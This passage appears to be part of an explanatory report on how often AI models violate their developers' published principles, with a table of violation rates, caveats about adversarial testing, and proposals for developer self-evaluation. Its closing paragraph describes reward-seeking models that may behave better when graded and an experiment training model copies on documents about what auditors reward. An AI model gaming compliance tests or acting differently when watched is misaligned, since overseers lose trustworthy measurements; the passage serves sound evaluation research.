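| Document | Older model | Newer model |
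|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | 15.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | 11.7% (GPT-4o) | 3.6% (GPT-5.2) |

The improvement is large, but its cause is uncertain. GPT-4o was not trained on the latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Google's Gemini 3 Pro violated the spec at a rate of 6.1%, so a model can follow much of it simply because many of its principles are common across the industry. The two companies' rates aren't directly comparable because their documents contain different requirements. Both companies have since released newer models.

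These rates come from conversations designed to provoke violations, so they probably overstate how often violations occur in ordinary use. The tests could also miss kinds of violations that the testing agent didn't try to provoke. For a hard constraint, even one violation in 10,000 conversations might be too many, and by the 3/n rule, ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 trials without a violation.

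Developers have begun to measure compliance themselves. In March 2026, OpenAI published its own tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. *SpecEval* proposes that, at a minimum, a model should satisfy its developer's principles when judged by the developer's own models. This would expose clear inconsistencies, but a judge with the same blind spots as the model would miss the violations that result from them. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan wants developers to report how closely their models follow the published principles and what the developers do to ensure it.

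Reward-seeking could distort all these measurements, because compliance tests are also graded. A developer could check for this by combining the two kinds of study. It would train one copy of a model on documents that say auditors reward following the published principles and another on documents that say auditors reward finished tasks, then give both copies the same compliance tests. If the two violation rates were about equal, a rate such as 2% would be much better evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is grading it.
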